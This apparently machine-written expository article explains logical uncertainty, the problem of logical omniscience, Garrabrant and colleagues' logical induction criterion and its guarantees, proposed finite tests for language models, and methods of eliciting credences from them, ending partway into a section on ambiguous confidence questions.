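# Language models as bounded reasoners under logical uncertainty

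## Why a limited reasoner can be unsure of what logic already settles

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim whose truth is already fixed by logic, mathematics or a program's definition. A mathematician can be unsure whether an unproved conjecture is true, and a programmer can be unsure what a long piece of code will print. More thinking or computing would help them, but more facts about the world would not. Philosophers and statisticians studied the topic first and found a gap in standard probability theory. It now also matters in practice for large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, which answer mathematical questions with limited computation and will give a probability for an answer if a user asks.

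The definition of π determines whether its 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit is a 7. A known procedure would find the digit given enough time, but nobody has the computing power. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, starts from this digit and reports a subjective probability of about 1/10 for each of its ten possible values. Tao (2026) gives an even more distant digit, the 10^10^10th, as an example of an open problem that anyone can generate at will.

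A credence is a probability that expresses how strongly a reasoner believes a claim. Bets can show why 10% is a sensible credence that a given distant digit of π is a 7. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the digit is a 7. The digit 7 appears 99,800 times in the first million digits after the decimal point. If that rate continues, a reasoner who buys tickets on a thousand distant digits at 30 cents each will spend $300 to collect about $100. A reasoner who sells the same tickets at 2 cents each will take in $20 and pay out about $100. Ten cents is the only price at which the reasoner should expect to avoid losing money both as a buyer and as a seller.

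The argument assumes that a pattern continues, which nobody had proved when Yuan wrote. Mathematicians call a number normal if every finite string of digits appears in it as often as it would in a random sequence, and Yuan described the normality of π as a wide open problem. Large computations, including David Bailey's tests on about four trillion base-16 digits, fit the conjecture without proving it, according to Lenz's *Has π been proven to be a normal number?* In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) generalize the reasoning into a rule that a reasoner who knows nothing relevant to a logical claim should give it a probability equal to the rate at which similar claims are true. They add the condition that no efficient way to guess the digits exists, because 10% would not be a sensible probability for anyone able to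 use such a method.

### The problem of logical omniscience

Standard probability theory has no room for that 10%. One of its basic rules is that if A implies B, then P(B) is at least P(A), because B is true in every case in which A is true. Now let A be the statement 1 + 1 = 2, which has probability 1, and let B be any theorem of arithmetic. The axioms of arithmetic already prove B, so within arithmetic A implies B, and therefore

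P(B) ≥ P(1 + 1 = 2) = 1.

If the axioms refute B, the same steps applied to "not B" give P(B) = 0. A finite calculation settles any digit of π, so a claim about a digit can only have probability 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this argument to the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7. If it is, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. The derivation doesn't depend on the length of the proof, so a theorem must have probability 1 even if its shortest proof would fill a library.

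Logical omniscience is the assumption that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. No mathematician satisfies it. Garrabrant and colleagues opened their 2017 paper with the example of the Riemann hypothesis, then a conjecture with a good deal of evidence behind it. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved it on November 20, 2026. Mathematicians could then move from fairly confident to certain, while a logically omniscient reasoner would have been certain from the start.

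Adding probabilities for unsettled mathematical statements while leaving the rest of classical logic unchanged can justify absurd bets. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for research on AI alignment, gives an example. Suppose a reasoner assigns probability 0.5 to the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π being odd. Either "odd" or "even" is false, and in classical logic a false mathematical statement implies anything, including that the reasoner will win $1 billion. So the reasoner seems to have a 0.5 chance of winning $1 billion and should pay up to $500 million to bet on the digit. The argument fails because the reasoner does not know which parity is false. It cannot derive the win from either one without first computing the digit, and after computing it, the reasoner would no longer assign 0.5. But a theory that assumes the reasoner knows every implication of every statement still allows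 the argument, so a workable theory has to keep track of which implications the reasoner has found.

### Early remedies

MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, notes that Kurt Gödel remarked on rational uncertainty about unproven mathematical statements. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the conflict between such uncertainty and probability theory at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed a weaker consistency requirement for limited reasoners. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested another weaker requirement, that a person must give a logical truth probability 1 only if they know it is a logical truth. Under Hacking's rule, someone who gives a theorem a probability of 10% moves to 100% after reading a proof, and the earlier estimate was not an error.

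Yuan credits the logician Haim Gaifman with the theorem that consistent probabilities over a mathematical theory are exactly those that come from a probability distribution over the theory's models, meaning the structures in which its axioms hold. A provable statement holds in every model, so every such distribution gives it probability 1. Gaifman later joined the search for a weaker requirement with a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources.

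One could still treat omniscience as a harmless idealization, like a frictionless plane. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, argued in 1983 that it does damage even to the theory of ordinary scientific evidence. He took up a puzzle from the philosopher Clark Glymour. In 1915 Einstein supported his new gravitational equations by showing that they explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. The anomaly e therefore already had probability 1, and Bayes' rule gives

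P(T | e) = P(e | T) × P(T) / P(e) = 1 × P(T) / 1 = P(T),

so the old evidence could not have raised anyone's confidence in the theory T. Yet it did. Garber's diagnosis was that the boost came from discovering that T entails e. That is a logical fact, and an omniscient Einstein would have known it as soon as he wrote the equations down. Garber also thought it absurd to treat ignorance of the least prime above one million (it is 1,000,003) as irrational, when nobody thinks it irrational not to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

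Garber's remedy was to shrink the language. For a given problem, the reasoner lists only the relevant sentences, including "T entails e", and treats each one as a unit without inner structure. The possible states of the world are then all the ways of marking these sentences true or false. Because "T entails e" is true in some states and false in others, the reasoner can assign it any credence between 0 and 1 and stay consistent. To give "entails" some of its usual meaning, Garber added the rule that e must have probability 1 given both T and "T entails e".

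The philosopher David Corfield gives an example of this kind of learning in a comment under Yuan's post. Someone has worked out a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that with the height set to zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. Suppose the chance that the formula is wrong and still passes this test was 10%. The probability of a pass was then 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so confidence in the formula rises to 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83%. The person already knew the area of the ring but learned a logical relation between it and the formula. Learning this could raise their confidence only because they had given the relation a probability below 1 beforehand.

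Philosophers disagree about whether Garber solved the puzzle about evidence. Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that approaches of this type cannot solve it and that classical Bayesian theory has a straightforward answer. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that later versions, which don't require the theory to strictly entail the evidence, are unsound or under-motivated.

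A simpler problem with Garber's rules is that, for the digit of π, they permit a credence of 99% as readily as one of 10%. Other proposals suspend the rule P(A) ≤ P(B) until someone proves that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues object that these proposals also leave open what the probability should be in the meantime. They developed logical induction, their own account of good belief under limited computation, to try to fill that gap.

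### Judging credences

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a credence was sensible. For decades mathematicians generally felt that a conjecture of Paul Erdős, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, was probably true, according to AIhub's *An AI solution to an 80 year old problem has shocked mathematicians* (2026). Then an OpenAI model refuted it. Their judgment may still have been reasonable given the evidence, since some claims that deserve 80% credence have to turn out false.

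A reasoner is well calibrated if, across many claims, its stated probabilities match how often the claims are true. Of a hundred claims to which it gives 70%, about seventy should be true. Calibration does not measure how much a reasoner knows. A reasoner who gives 10% to "this digit is a 7" for each digit in a long run is well calibrated, and so is one who computes every digit and answers 0% or 100%.

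The Brier score distinguishes better probability estimates from worse ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better. If one of ten digits is a 7, a reasoner who gives each digit a 10% chance of being the 7 scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 on the true claim and 0.01 on each of the nine false ones, an average of 0.09. Answering 30% each time averages 0.13 and answering 50% averages 0.25, while computing the digits and answering with certainty gives 0.

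Both measures require the right answers, which nobody has for an open conjecture, but coherence can be checked without them. A set of credences is coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced them all. For example, the ten claims "the digit is a 0", "the digit is a 1" and so on up to 9 exclude one another and cover every case, so their probabilities must add up to 100%. Ten credences of 10% are coherent, but so are 91% for the 7 and 1% for each of the others, so coherent credences can still be badly supported.

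If exactly one of ten claims is true, a reasoner's credences in them should add up to 100%. Ten credences of 15% add up to 150%, and a bettor can profit from the error. The reasoner will pay 15 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a given claim is true. The bettor sells the reasoner all ten tickets for $1.50, pays out $1 on the winning ticket, and keeps 50 cents. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this one, which the reasoner considers fair but which guarantees the reasoner a loss.

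The bettor in this example did not need to know any digit of π. Suppose instead that the bettor has computed the digit and found that it is a 3. If the bettor then sells the reasoner a ticket on 7 for 10 cents, the reasoner loses in every logically possible world, because mathematics rules out any digit but 3. By the classical definition, this is also a Dutch book. As Garrabrant and colleagues note, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe from such bets. A coherence test for a limited reasoner therefore has to specify which logical relations the reasoner should have noticed. It is fair to expect the reasoner to give the ten possible digits probabilities that add up to 100%, but not to know the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit.

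### What a language model can compute

How much a language model can be expected to work out depends on how much it gets to compute. The model is a neural network that takes in text, cut into words or pieces of words called tokens, and gives a probability for each possible next token. In a single pass, it sends the text through a fixed stack of layers, each of which recombines the numbers from the layer below. The number of layers is the same for "2 + 2 =" as for a question about a distant digit of π. A chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer, allows more computation. The model adds each new token to its input and runs again, so writing a thousand tokens gives it a thousand more passes, and the text stores partial results. The programmer Simon Willison published a trace in which a model adds two thirteen-digit numbers the way schoolchildren do, lining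 them up and carrying from right to left. Tool use extends this further by letting the model write a program, which an ordinary computer runs, returning the result as text.

The sensible credence depends on these budgets. A model that has to answer in one pass, and has not memorized the 87,653rd digit of π, should assign a probability of 10% to that digit being a 7. With a tool that runs code, the same model can find the digit almost at once, and 10% would be a poor answer. No available budget is enough to compute the 10¹⁰⁰th digit, so 10% remains sensible there.

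Three questions determine whether language models offer a practical answer to the problem of logical omniscience. Is each credence sensible, given the computation the model had? Are the credences consistent with one another, so that those for ten mutually exclusive and exhaustive options add up to 100% even when each option comes up in a separate conversation? And do the credences change reasonably as the model thinks?

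Testing whether a number is prime illustrates how a reasoner's credence can reasonably change. Yuan notes that before any divisibility tests, a good guess for the probability that a large number N is prime is 1/ln N, or about 0.43% for a number near 10¹⁰⁰. After checking the last digit, the reasoner should lower its credence to 0 if N is even or raise it to about 0.87% if N is odd. The two cases are equally likely and average to the original 0.43%, so the reasoner cannot expect beforehand that its credence will rise or fall on average. A model whose confidence rose steadily as it wrote, whatever the number, would violate this condition.

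## The logical induction criterion and what it guarantees

A bettor who knows one more logical fact than a reasoner can win money from that reasoner, so a standard for limited reasoners cannot require safety from every bet. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) keeps the betting test but limits the bettors. Its logical induction criterion requires that no bettor with limited computing power can make unlimited profits from the reasoner's credences while risking only a limited amount. The paper proves that a computer program can meet this criterion. It also lists 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from reasoning about logical claims, and shows that a program that meets the criterion has versions of 12 of them.

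### Shares, prices and traders

The reasoner works in numbered days, with more computing power each day. Every day it publishes credences in sentences of a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Its credence in a sentence φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is also the price at which it must buy or sell shares in φ. A share pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false.

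The reasoner has to write down its credences, because otherwise it would be unclear whether it already believes something or could merely work it out. Most people know that "1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even" is true. With thirty ones in the sum, they would have to count, which is a computation they may not have done yet.

A deductive process supplies the reasoner with newly proved statements over time. Formally, it is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁, D₂, D₃, …, each containing the one before. In the standard example, Dₙ is the set for day n and holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. A theorem whose shortest proof takes a million characters therefore appears on day 1,000,000. The reasoner's task is to assign accurate probabilities to such theorems long before that day.

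A trader is a program that issues buy and sell orders each day, in amounts that can depend on all the prices so far. The criterion covers only efficiently computable traders, which produce their orders for day n in at most polynomial time (n² or n³ steps, for example, but not 2ⁿ). Polynomial time is a convenient cutoff. A narrower class of traders would make the criterion easier to meet, and the resulting reasoner would need less computation but detect fewer patterns.

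A trader can make money without an opinion about whether a claim is true. If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 45 cents, a trader can buy a share of φ, sell a share of "not not φ" and keep 5 cents without knowing what φ means. A trader can therefore improve the prices by knowing a single fact about how two of them should relate. Garrabrant and colleagues see this as a major difference from older methods of combining the advice of many experts, in which each expert has to predict the outcome.

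To avoid a paradox, the definition also requires that orders change continuously as prices change. Let χ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader bought χ at every price below 50 cents and sold it at every other price, no price would balance its orders. If its orders instead changed continuously from buying to selling, there would be some price at which it did neither, and the reasoner could choose that price.

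Many of a trader's shares may stay unsettled for a long time, so the definition of beating the reasoner must value them before they settle. On each day, it considers every way of marking sentences true or false that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with what the deductive process has proved so far. Each of these assignments gives the trader's cash and shares a total value. The trader exploits the prices if these values, across all days and assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a sequence of daily prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

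Under this definition, a trader can profit even from claims that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but settle neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process proves "φ or ψ", every remaining assignment makes φ or ψ true, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the reasoner kept offering these prices, the trader could repeat the purchase forever.

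### How one trader forces a price up

Suppose a simple rule generates a new arithmetical claim φₙ on each day n. All the claims are theorems, but their proofs get longer, and the deductive process proves φₙ only on day 3n. The reasoner prices every new claim at 30 cents. A trader buys one share of the day's new claim whenever it holds no unsettled share.

| Day | What happens | Trader's worth in the worst case |
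|---|---|---|
| 1 | The trader buys φ₁ for $0.30 | −$0.30 |
| 3 | A proof of φ₁ arrives, and the trader buys φ₃ for $0.30 | $0.40 |
| 9 | A proof of φ₃ arrives, and the trader buys φ₉ for $0.30 | $1.10 |
| 27 | A proof of φ₉ arrives, and the trader buys φ₂₇ for $0.30 | $1.80 |

The trader never risks more than 30 cents of its own money, and it gains 70 cents with each proof. Its worth is bounded below and grows without limit, so prices that stay at 30 cents forever violate the criterion. Prices that stay at 60 cents would also violate it, because the trader would still gain 40 cents per proof. So would any prices that fall short of $1 by a fixed margin on infinitely many days. A logical inductor's price for φₙ on day n must therefore approach $1, although the proof of φₙ arrives only on day 3n. The argument would still work if the proof arrived on day 2ⁿ or later.

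To satisfy the continuity rule, the trader can buy a whole share at any price up to 90 cents, a fraction of a share between 90 and 95 cents, and nothing above that. Similar traders with thresholds closer to $1 push the price the rest of the way to $1. The trader also has to check for a proof within its own time limit, so it treats a share as unsettled until a quick check finds one. This may delay its next purchase but does not stop its profits from growing.

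The trader's profits in this example grow slowly. The trader needs ten proofs to earn $7, and the tenth arrives on day 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The criterion sets no deadline for correcting the prices, so a logical inductor may price these claims at 30 cents for a million days, as long as it does not do so forever.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm first lists all efficiently computable traders by going through every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. It runs each program up to the paired limit and counts any failure to produce a valid order as no trade. On day n, the algorithm uses the first n traders on the list.

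The next step caps each trader's losses. For every trader and every whole number of dollars b, the algorithm makes a copy of the trader and scales down its orders so that the copy cannot lose more than b dollars under any assignment that is still possible. For example, a trader who sells the theorems in the example above at 30 cents each loses 70 cents every time one is proved. A copy with a budget of $2 has 60 cents left after two losses, so the algorithm scales down its third sale to six-sevenths of a share. After that loss, the copy is bankrupt and stops trading.

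The algorithm then adds the copies together into one large trader, giving copy b of trader k the weight 2^(−k−b). These weights limit the copies' combined losses to at most $2. If any trader could exploit the prices, some copy of it could as well, and the large trader would exploit them too because it would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited profits. The algorithm therefore only has to set prices that the large trader cannot exploit.

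It does so by finding prices at which the large trader cannot gain. Imagine adjusting the price p of each claim by the number of shares that the large trader wants at that price, counting sales as negative, and keeping the result between 0 and 1:

new price = max(0, min(1, p + shares wanted)).

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At such a fixed point, for each claim, the large trader either makes no trade, buys shares at $1, or sells shares at $0, so it cannot make money.

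For example, a market might have one claim, priced at p, and two traders. The first trader orders 0.5 × (0.8 − p) shares and the second orders 0.25 × (0.2 − p). The orders cancel at p = 0.6, where the first trader buys a tenth of a share and the second sells a tenth. The price is closer to 0.8 than to 0.2 because the first trader orders twice as many shares for the same gap between the price and its own estimate.

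Exact fixed points can involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough to a fixed point. On day n it accepts prices that limit the large trader's gain to 2^(−n) dollars under every assignment. The large trader's total gain is therefore at most $1, so it cannot exploit the prices, and neither can any trader inside it.

This mechanism also drives up the price in the 30-cent example. Once the buyer of cheap theorems joins the large trader, 30 cents can remain a fixed point only if other traders sell as many shares as that buyer buys. Those sellers lose money with every proof until their budgets run out.

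The algorithm starts with no understanding of mathematics. If a theorem prover supplies the deductive process, the algorithm receives only a stream of statements such as "sentence 8517 is false" and "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true", from which it has to build its credences in all of arithmetic. In their shorter 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the way their algorithm updates its credences is not very transparent. The credences are prices found by searching over many traders' orders, and the search doesn't produce a line of argument that a person could follow.

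### Patterns, frequencies and coherence

The 30-cent example is an instance of a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call provability induction. If an efficient procedure lists a sequence of theorems, a logical inductor's credence in the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, however long the proofs are. If it lists refutable claims instead, the credence approaches 0. The procedure does not have to prove or refute the claims it lists.

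Suppose, for example, that a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but that the axioms cannot prove this for all inputs at once. Running the program on a single input proves the claim for that input, but this might take longer than the age of the universe. A logical inductor assigns a high probability to the claim for the nth input by day n at the latest. "Logical Induction" compares this to G. H. Hardy, who could have come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

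Similar theorems cover whether programs ever stop running. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for all programs. But if an efficient procedure lists programs that all stop, a logical inductor learns to expect each of them to stop. If the listed programs all run forever, the inductor learns not to expect them to stop within any computable number of steps, even where the axioms cannot prove that they run forever.

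Many sequences have no pattern that an efficient procedure could find. One example is a sequence of claims of the form "this digit of π is a 7", where the position of the nth digit grows extremely fast with n. Some of these claims are true and others are false, so provability induction does not apply. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a sequence pseudorandom with frequency p if the fraction of true claims approaches p in every infinite subset that an efficient rule can select, even when the rule uses the market's prices. They prove that a logical inductor's credence in the nth claim on day n then also approaches p.

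The proof again uses a trader. If the price of these claims kept returning to 15 cents while only a tenth of them were true, a trader could sell shares at 15 cents and pay out 10 cents on average. It could limit its risk by capping the number of unsettled shares at any one time. The result is the 10% credence that seemed sensible for distant digits of π, assuming no efficient method predicts those digits. If somebody found a rule for picking out digits that were sevens more than a tenth of the time, a trader could use it, and 10 cents would no longer be a stable price.

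The coherence theorems specify which logical relations a limited reasoner should have noticed. Suppose an efficient procedure lists groups of claims, and for each group the axioms prove that exactly one claim is true. Then the sum of a logical inductor's credences in the nth group on day n approaches 1 as n grows. For the slow program above, the inductor's credences in the outputs 0, 1 and 2 add up to about 1 long before anyone could run the program. If the sum stayed above 1, a trader could repeatedly run a Dutch book against the inductor. The theorem extends to other linear relations. For example, if exactly three claims in each group of seven are true, the seven credences eventually add up to about 3, even if the inductor cannot tell which three are true.

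On any given day, however, a logical inductor's credences may be badly incoherent. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an inductor that on day 17 assigns 12% to "φ and ψ" but only 1% to ψ. The usual formula for conditional probability divides the first by the second, which would give φ a probability of 1,200% given ψ.

Prices become fully coherent only in the limit. The price of each sentence must converge, because if it kept swinging, a trader could make unlimited profit by buying low and selling high. The limiting prices form a probability distribution that assigns 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence. If φ implies ψ, the limiting price of φ is no higher than that of ψ.

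Even a trivial method can eventually assign the right probability to every claim that can be proved or refuted. Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)*, an informal guide to the 2016 paper, describes one that searches through all proofs, gives probability 1 to whatever it has proved and 0 to whatever it has refuted, and gives 1/2 to everything else. Until this method computes a digit of π, it assigns 50% to each of the ten possible values. A trader could sell it one share in each value for a total of $5, pay out $1 on the correct one, and repeat this with the next digit. The logical induction criterion rules the method out because traders can exploit it in this way before it finds the proofs.

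A logical inductor also develops accurate credences about its own current credences, even when a sentence refers to its own price. Suppose the nth sentence in a sequence is true exactly when its price on day n is below 80 cents. As n grows, that price approaches 80 cents. It gets so close that no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 cents it will fall on, and neither buying nor selling at that price is profitable.

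### Why calibration is hard to define

Even a sensible reasoner can look badly calibrated when many logical claims depend on the same fact. Garrabrant and colleagues show this with a sequence of claims in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every claim in a cluster is equivalent to the statement that a certain digit of π is even. The Ackermann function determines the positions of these digits, and it grows so fast that computing the digits soon becomes infeasible.

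A reasoner who cannot predict the digits should assign 50% to each claim. But each cluster contains slightly more than 90% of all the claims made by the time it ends. At that point, more than 90% of the claims so far are true if the cluster's digit is even, and fewer than 10% are true if it is odd. The overall frequency of true claims therefore swings back and forth forever as new clusters are added. A reasoner who always answered 50% would look well calibrated only on the rare days when the frequency passed through 50%.

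This may be hard to correct by checking the reasoner's conditional probabilities, such as its credence in the latest claim given the truth or falsity of all the earlier ones. The first n − 1 claims could turn out in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, so recovering the credence in a single claim would mean combining exponentially many conditional probabilities. Small errors in them could make the result useless.

The calibration theorem in "Logical Induction" is weaker than ordinary calibration. It applies to a sequence of claims that the axioms can settle, when a logical inductor assigns infinitely many of them probabilities between, say, 79% and 81%. If the frequency of truth among the claims in that range converges, it converges to a value in the range. If it does not converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to the range infinitely often, but it may be far from it in between.

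Even ordinary calibration is easy to fake. Suppose a reasoner gives 80% to a hundred claims and only sixty of them are true. It could then give 80% to another hundred claims that it knows to be true. Now 160 of its 200 claims at 80% are true, so it looks perfectly calibrated, although its credences have become worse.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also prove a stronger property, which they call unbiasedness. It applies to any efficient rule for selecting claims, including rules that depend on the prices. If the average gap between the inductor's credences and the truth converges on the selected claims, it converges to zero. In the example above, a rule that selected only the known truths would show that the reasoner is biased, because its average credence in them is 80% while all of them are true.

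The average gap is guaranteed to converge to zero if the selected claims are far enough apart for an efficient program to determine whether each one is true before the inductor assigns a credence to the next. Without such feedback, a long run of claims can all depend on one unknown digit, which can keep the average gap from converging. "Logical Induction" also extends its result on pseudorandom sequences to these clusters of claims, and shows that the inductor's credences in them approach 50% if the digits are hard to predict. Those credences are sensible even though the inductor's calibration record looks terrible.

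### What the guarantees leave open

All of these guarantees concern what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after setting every credence to 0 on day 23, or after changing its credences in any way on any finite number of days. A finite record of credences therefore cannot prove or disprove that a reasoner is a logical inductor. Even a foolish-looking record could come from a logical inductor, and a sensible record could continue in a way that a trader exploits.

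No formula can give the day by which the credences become reliable for all theorems. Suppose a computable function gave, for every theorem φ and every margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. Anyone could then determine whether an arbitrary sentence is provable by running two searches in parallel. One would look for a proof of the sentence. The other would look for a margin ε and a day, later than the one the function gives for that margin, on which the sentence's price was at or below 1 − ε. If the sentence is provable, the first search eventually succeeds. If it is not, its price converges to a limit below 1, so the second search eventually succeeds. But no algorithm can decide provability in theories as strong as Peano arithmetic. This result does not exclude useful bounds for special classes of claims, but the 2016 paper does not provide any.

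The algorithm's running time is also impractical. To check one candidate list of prices by brute force, it has to go through every way of marking the traded sentences true or false. With 100 independent sentences there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰, and the algorithm may have to check a great many lists on a single day. Garrabrant and colleagues say they do not intend logical inductors for practical use. They compare their algorithm with Ray Solomonoff's ideal theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out exactly but which has influenced practical methods for combining predictions. They leave open the empirical question of whether simplified versions of logical induction would work well in practice.

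A user also cannot direct the algorithm's effort, for example toward claims related to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Glymour's puzzle about old evidence remains largely open too. A logical inductor finds new patterns in facts it already had, but it does so by going through every efficient method in turn, which poorly describes how Einstein arrived at general relativity. The theory covers only credences, but Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer later developed a theory of bounded inductive rationality for choices.

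The guarantees are weakest for undecidable sentences, which the axioms can neither prove nor refute. The limiting credence in such a sentence lies strictly between 0 and 1. Arbital's example is the axiom of choice, which the other standard axioms of set theory do not settle. A logical inductor working from those other axioms never becomes certain of the axiom of choice either way, and in the limit it gives at least as much credence to anything that axiom implies. Another theorem guarantees a wider margin from 0 and 1 for sentences with shorter descriptions, but the margin depends on an unknown constant. These guarantees do not determine whether the credence should end up near 5% or near 95%.

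Mathematicians usually become more confident in a conjecture about every whole number as they check more cases. Gaifman proposed that a good reasoner's credence in such a conjecture should approach certainty as it sees that every case holds. No computable method can satisfy this requirement and also be coherent in the limit, so logical inductors do not satisfy it. For example, a logical inductor learns to be confident that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction shorter than any particular computable length, even an enormous one. But if its theorems come from Peano arithmetic, its credence that there is no such proof of any length does not approach 1.

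### From guarantees to tests

The properties in these theorems can still suggest tests for language models, with a finite sample of questions replacing the infinite sequence and a larger computing budget replacing later days. A model that fails such a test has a fault that matters in practice, even though a logical inductor could have the same fault on any given day. A pass is weaker evidence for a language model than for the 2016 algorithm, because the model was trained on much existing mathematics and may be repeating an answer from it. The table pairs each property with a possible test.

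| Property of a logical inductor in the limit | Finite test on a language model | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| It gives high credence to theorems from an efficiently generated sequence before their proofs arrive | Generate claims that a hidden rule makes true, show the model some settled cases, and ask for its credence in cases too long to compute | Patterns that the tester did not think of, and how many settled cases the model would need for harder ones |
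| Its credences match the frequency of truth in pseudorandom sequences | Ask whether particular distant digits of π are a 7, without tools, and compare the answers with 10% | Other efficient ways to select digits, and whether the model worked out the frequency or remembered it |
| Its credences are calibrated wherever the frequency of truth converges | Group many settled claims by the model's credence and compare each group with the fraction that is true | Hidden links between claims, which can make thousands of questions count as one |
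| No efficient rule for selecting claims reveals a lasting bias | Choose selection rules in advance, such as "claims about primes", and compare average credence with the fraction that is true | All the rules that nobody tried |
| Its credences come to respect logical relations that an efficient procedure can list | Ask about mutually exclusive and exhaustive options in separate conversations and add up the credences | Relations outside the sample, and whether credences that add up correctly are also accurate |
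| Its credences settle and become fully coherent | Give the model more and more computation and measure whether its credences stabilize and its incoherence shrinks | Budgets beyond the largest one tested, where the trend could stop or reverse |
| Its limiting credence in an undecidable sentence is neither 0 nor 1 | Ask about sentences known to be independent of stated axioms, without mentioning their independence | The limit itself, and whether an answer of 0% or 100% is only rounding |
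| Its credences about its own current credences are accurate | Ask the model to predict the probability it would give to a claim, then ask for that probability in a new conversation | Self-referential claims, and differences caused by the wording of the two questions |
| No efficiently computable trader exploits its credences | Run a fixed set of betting strategies against the model's credences and record their guaranteed profit | Every other strategy, and the difference between a large profit and an unlimited one |

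## How a probability is obtained from a language model

A logical inductor outputs its credences directly, as prices. A language model outputs probabilities for the next token of a text, so a researcher who wants its credence in a conjecture needs an elicitation method to turn that output into a probability for the claim. Five methods are in common use, and they can give different probabilities for the same claim.

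### Methods of elicitation

The researcher can read the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens for "true" and "false". The prompt contains the claim and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and it ends just before the answer letter. If the model gives 60% to "A" and 20% to "B", the researcher divides 60 by the total of 80 and records a credence of 75%. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used such prompts to have models check answers they had just produced. The result reflects what a model can judge in a single pass, and it depends heavily on the prompt. Without worked examples, the models' probabilities for their own answers were typically close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding examples mainly improved the calibration.

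Asking for a percentage in words is simpler. It works with any model, including those whose developers hide the token probabilities, and it lets the model reason before answering. But the number is generated text, so the same question can produce 70% once and 85% the next time. Some models also give almost the same number for everything. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models tuned to follow instructions state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave models ready-made answers and asked how likely each was to be correct. The models rated correct answers only about 6 points higher than plausible wrong ones. On trivia questions, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with another could raise the stated probability by 11 points on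 average.

A researcher can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. If 40 of the 50 agree, the model's credence in that answer is 80%. Because this method measures how much the answers vary, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a credence of 100% in it. The share also depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities from which the program draws each token. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and the only other answer 40% of the time at the standard temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the same model gives the first answer about 98% of the time.

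Long arguments often express confidence in phrases such as "very likely" instead of numbers. A second model can read the text and estimate how confident its writer is. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested this ability in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*. They gave people and ten models sentences in which a named speaker calls something likely, doubtful or almost certain, and asked for the speaker's probability, regardless of the reader's own view. Seven of the ten models gave numbers similar to people's. When the claims were checkable facts, however, whether a claim was true affected the models' numbers far more than people's. A model that reads an argument about a conjecture may therefore report its own probability for the conjecture instead of the writer's.

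In the remaining method, the researcher cuts off a chain of thought partway through, adds a request for an answer or a probability, and records what the model produces. Repeating this at several points gives a series of credences over time. Each credence belongs to the model together with the text it has written so far. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, let two models start reasoning about the same case several times and asked for a probability several times after each start. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the starts. A forced answer can mislead because the interruption is an unusual prompt, and the model might have reached a different answer if left to finish.

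### Four events behind one question

The question "How confident are you?" is ambiguous when it is about an open conjecture. It can refer to the probability that the conjecture is true, that someone will prove it, that the model itself will prove it, or that the answer the model just gave is correct. The table gives invented probabilities that a sensible model could assign to these four claims at once.

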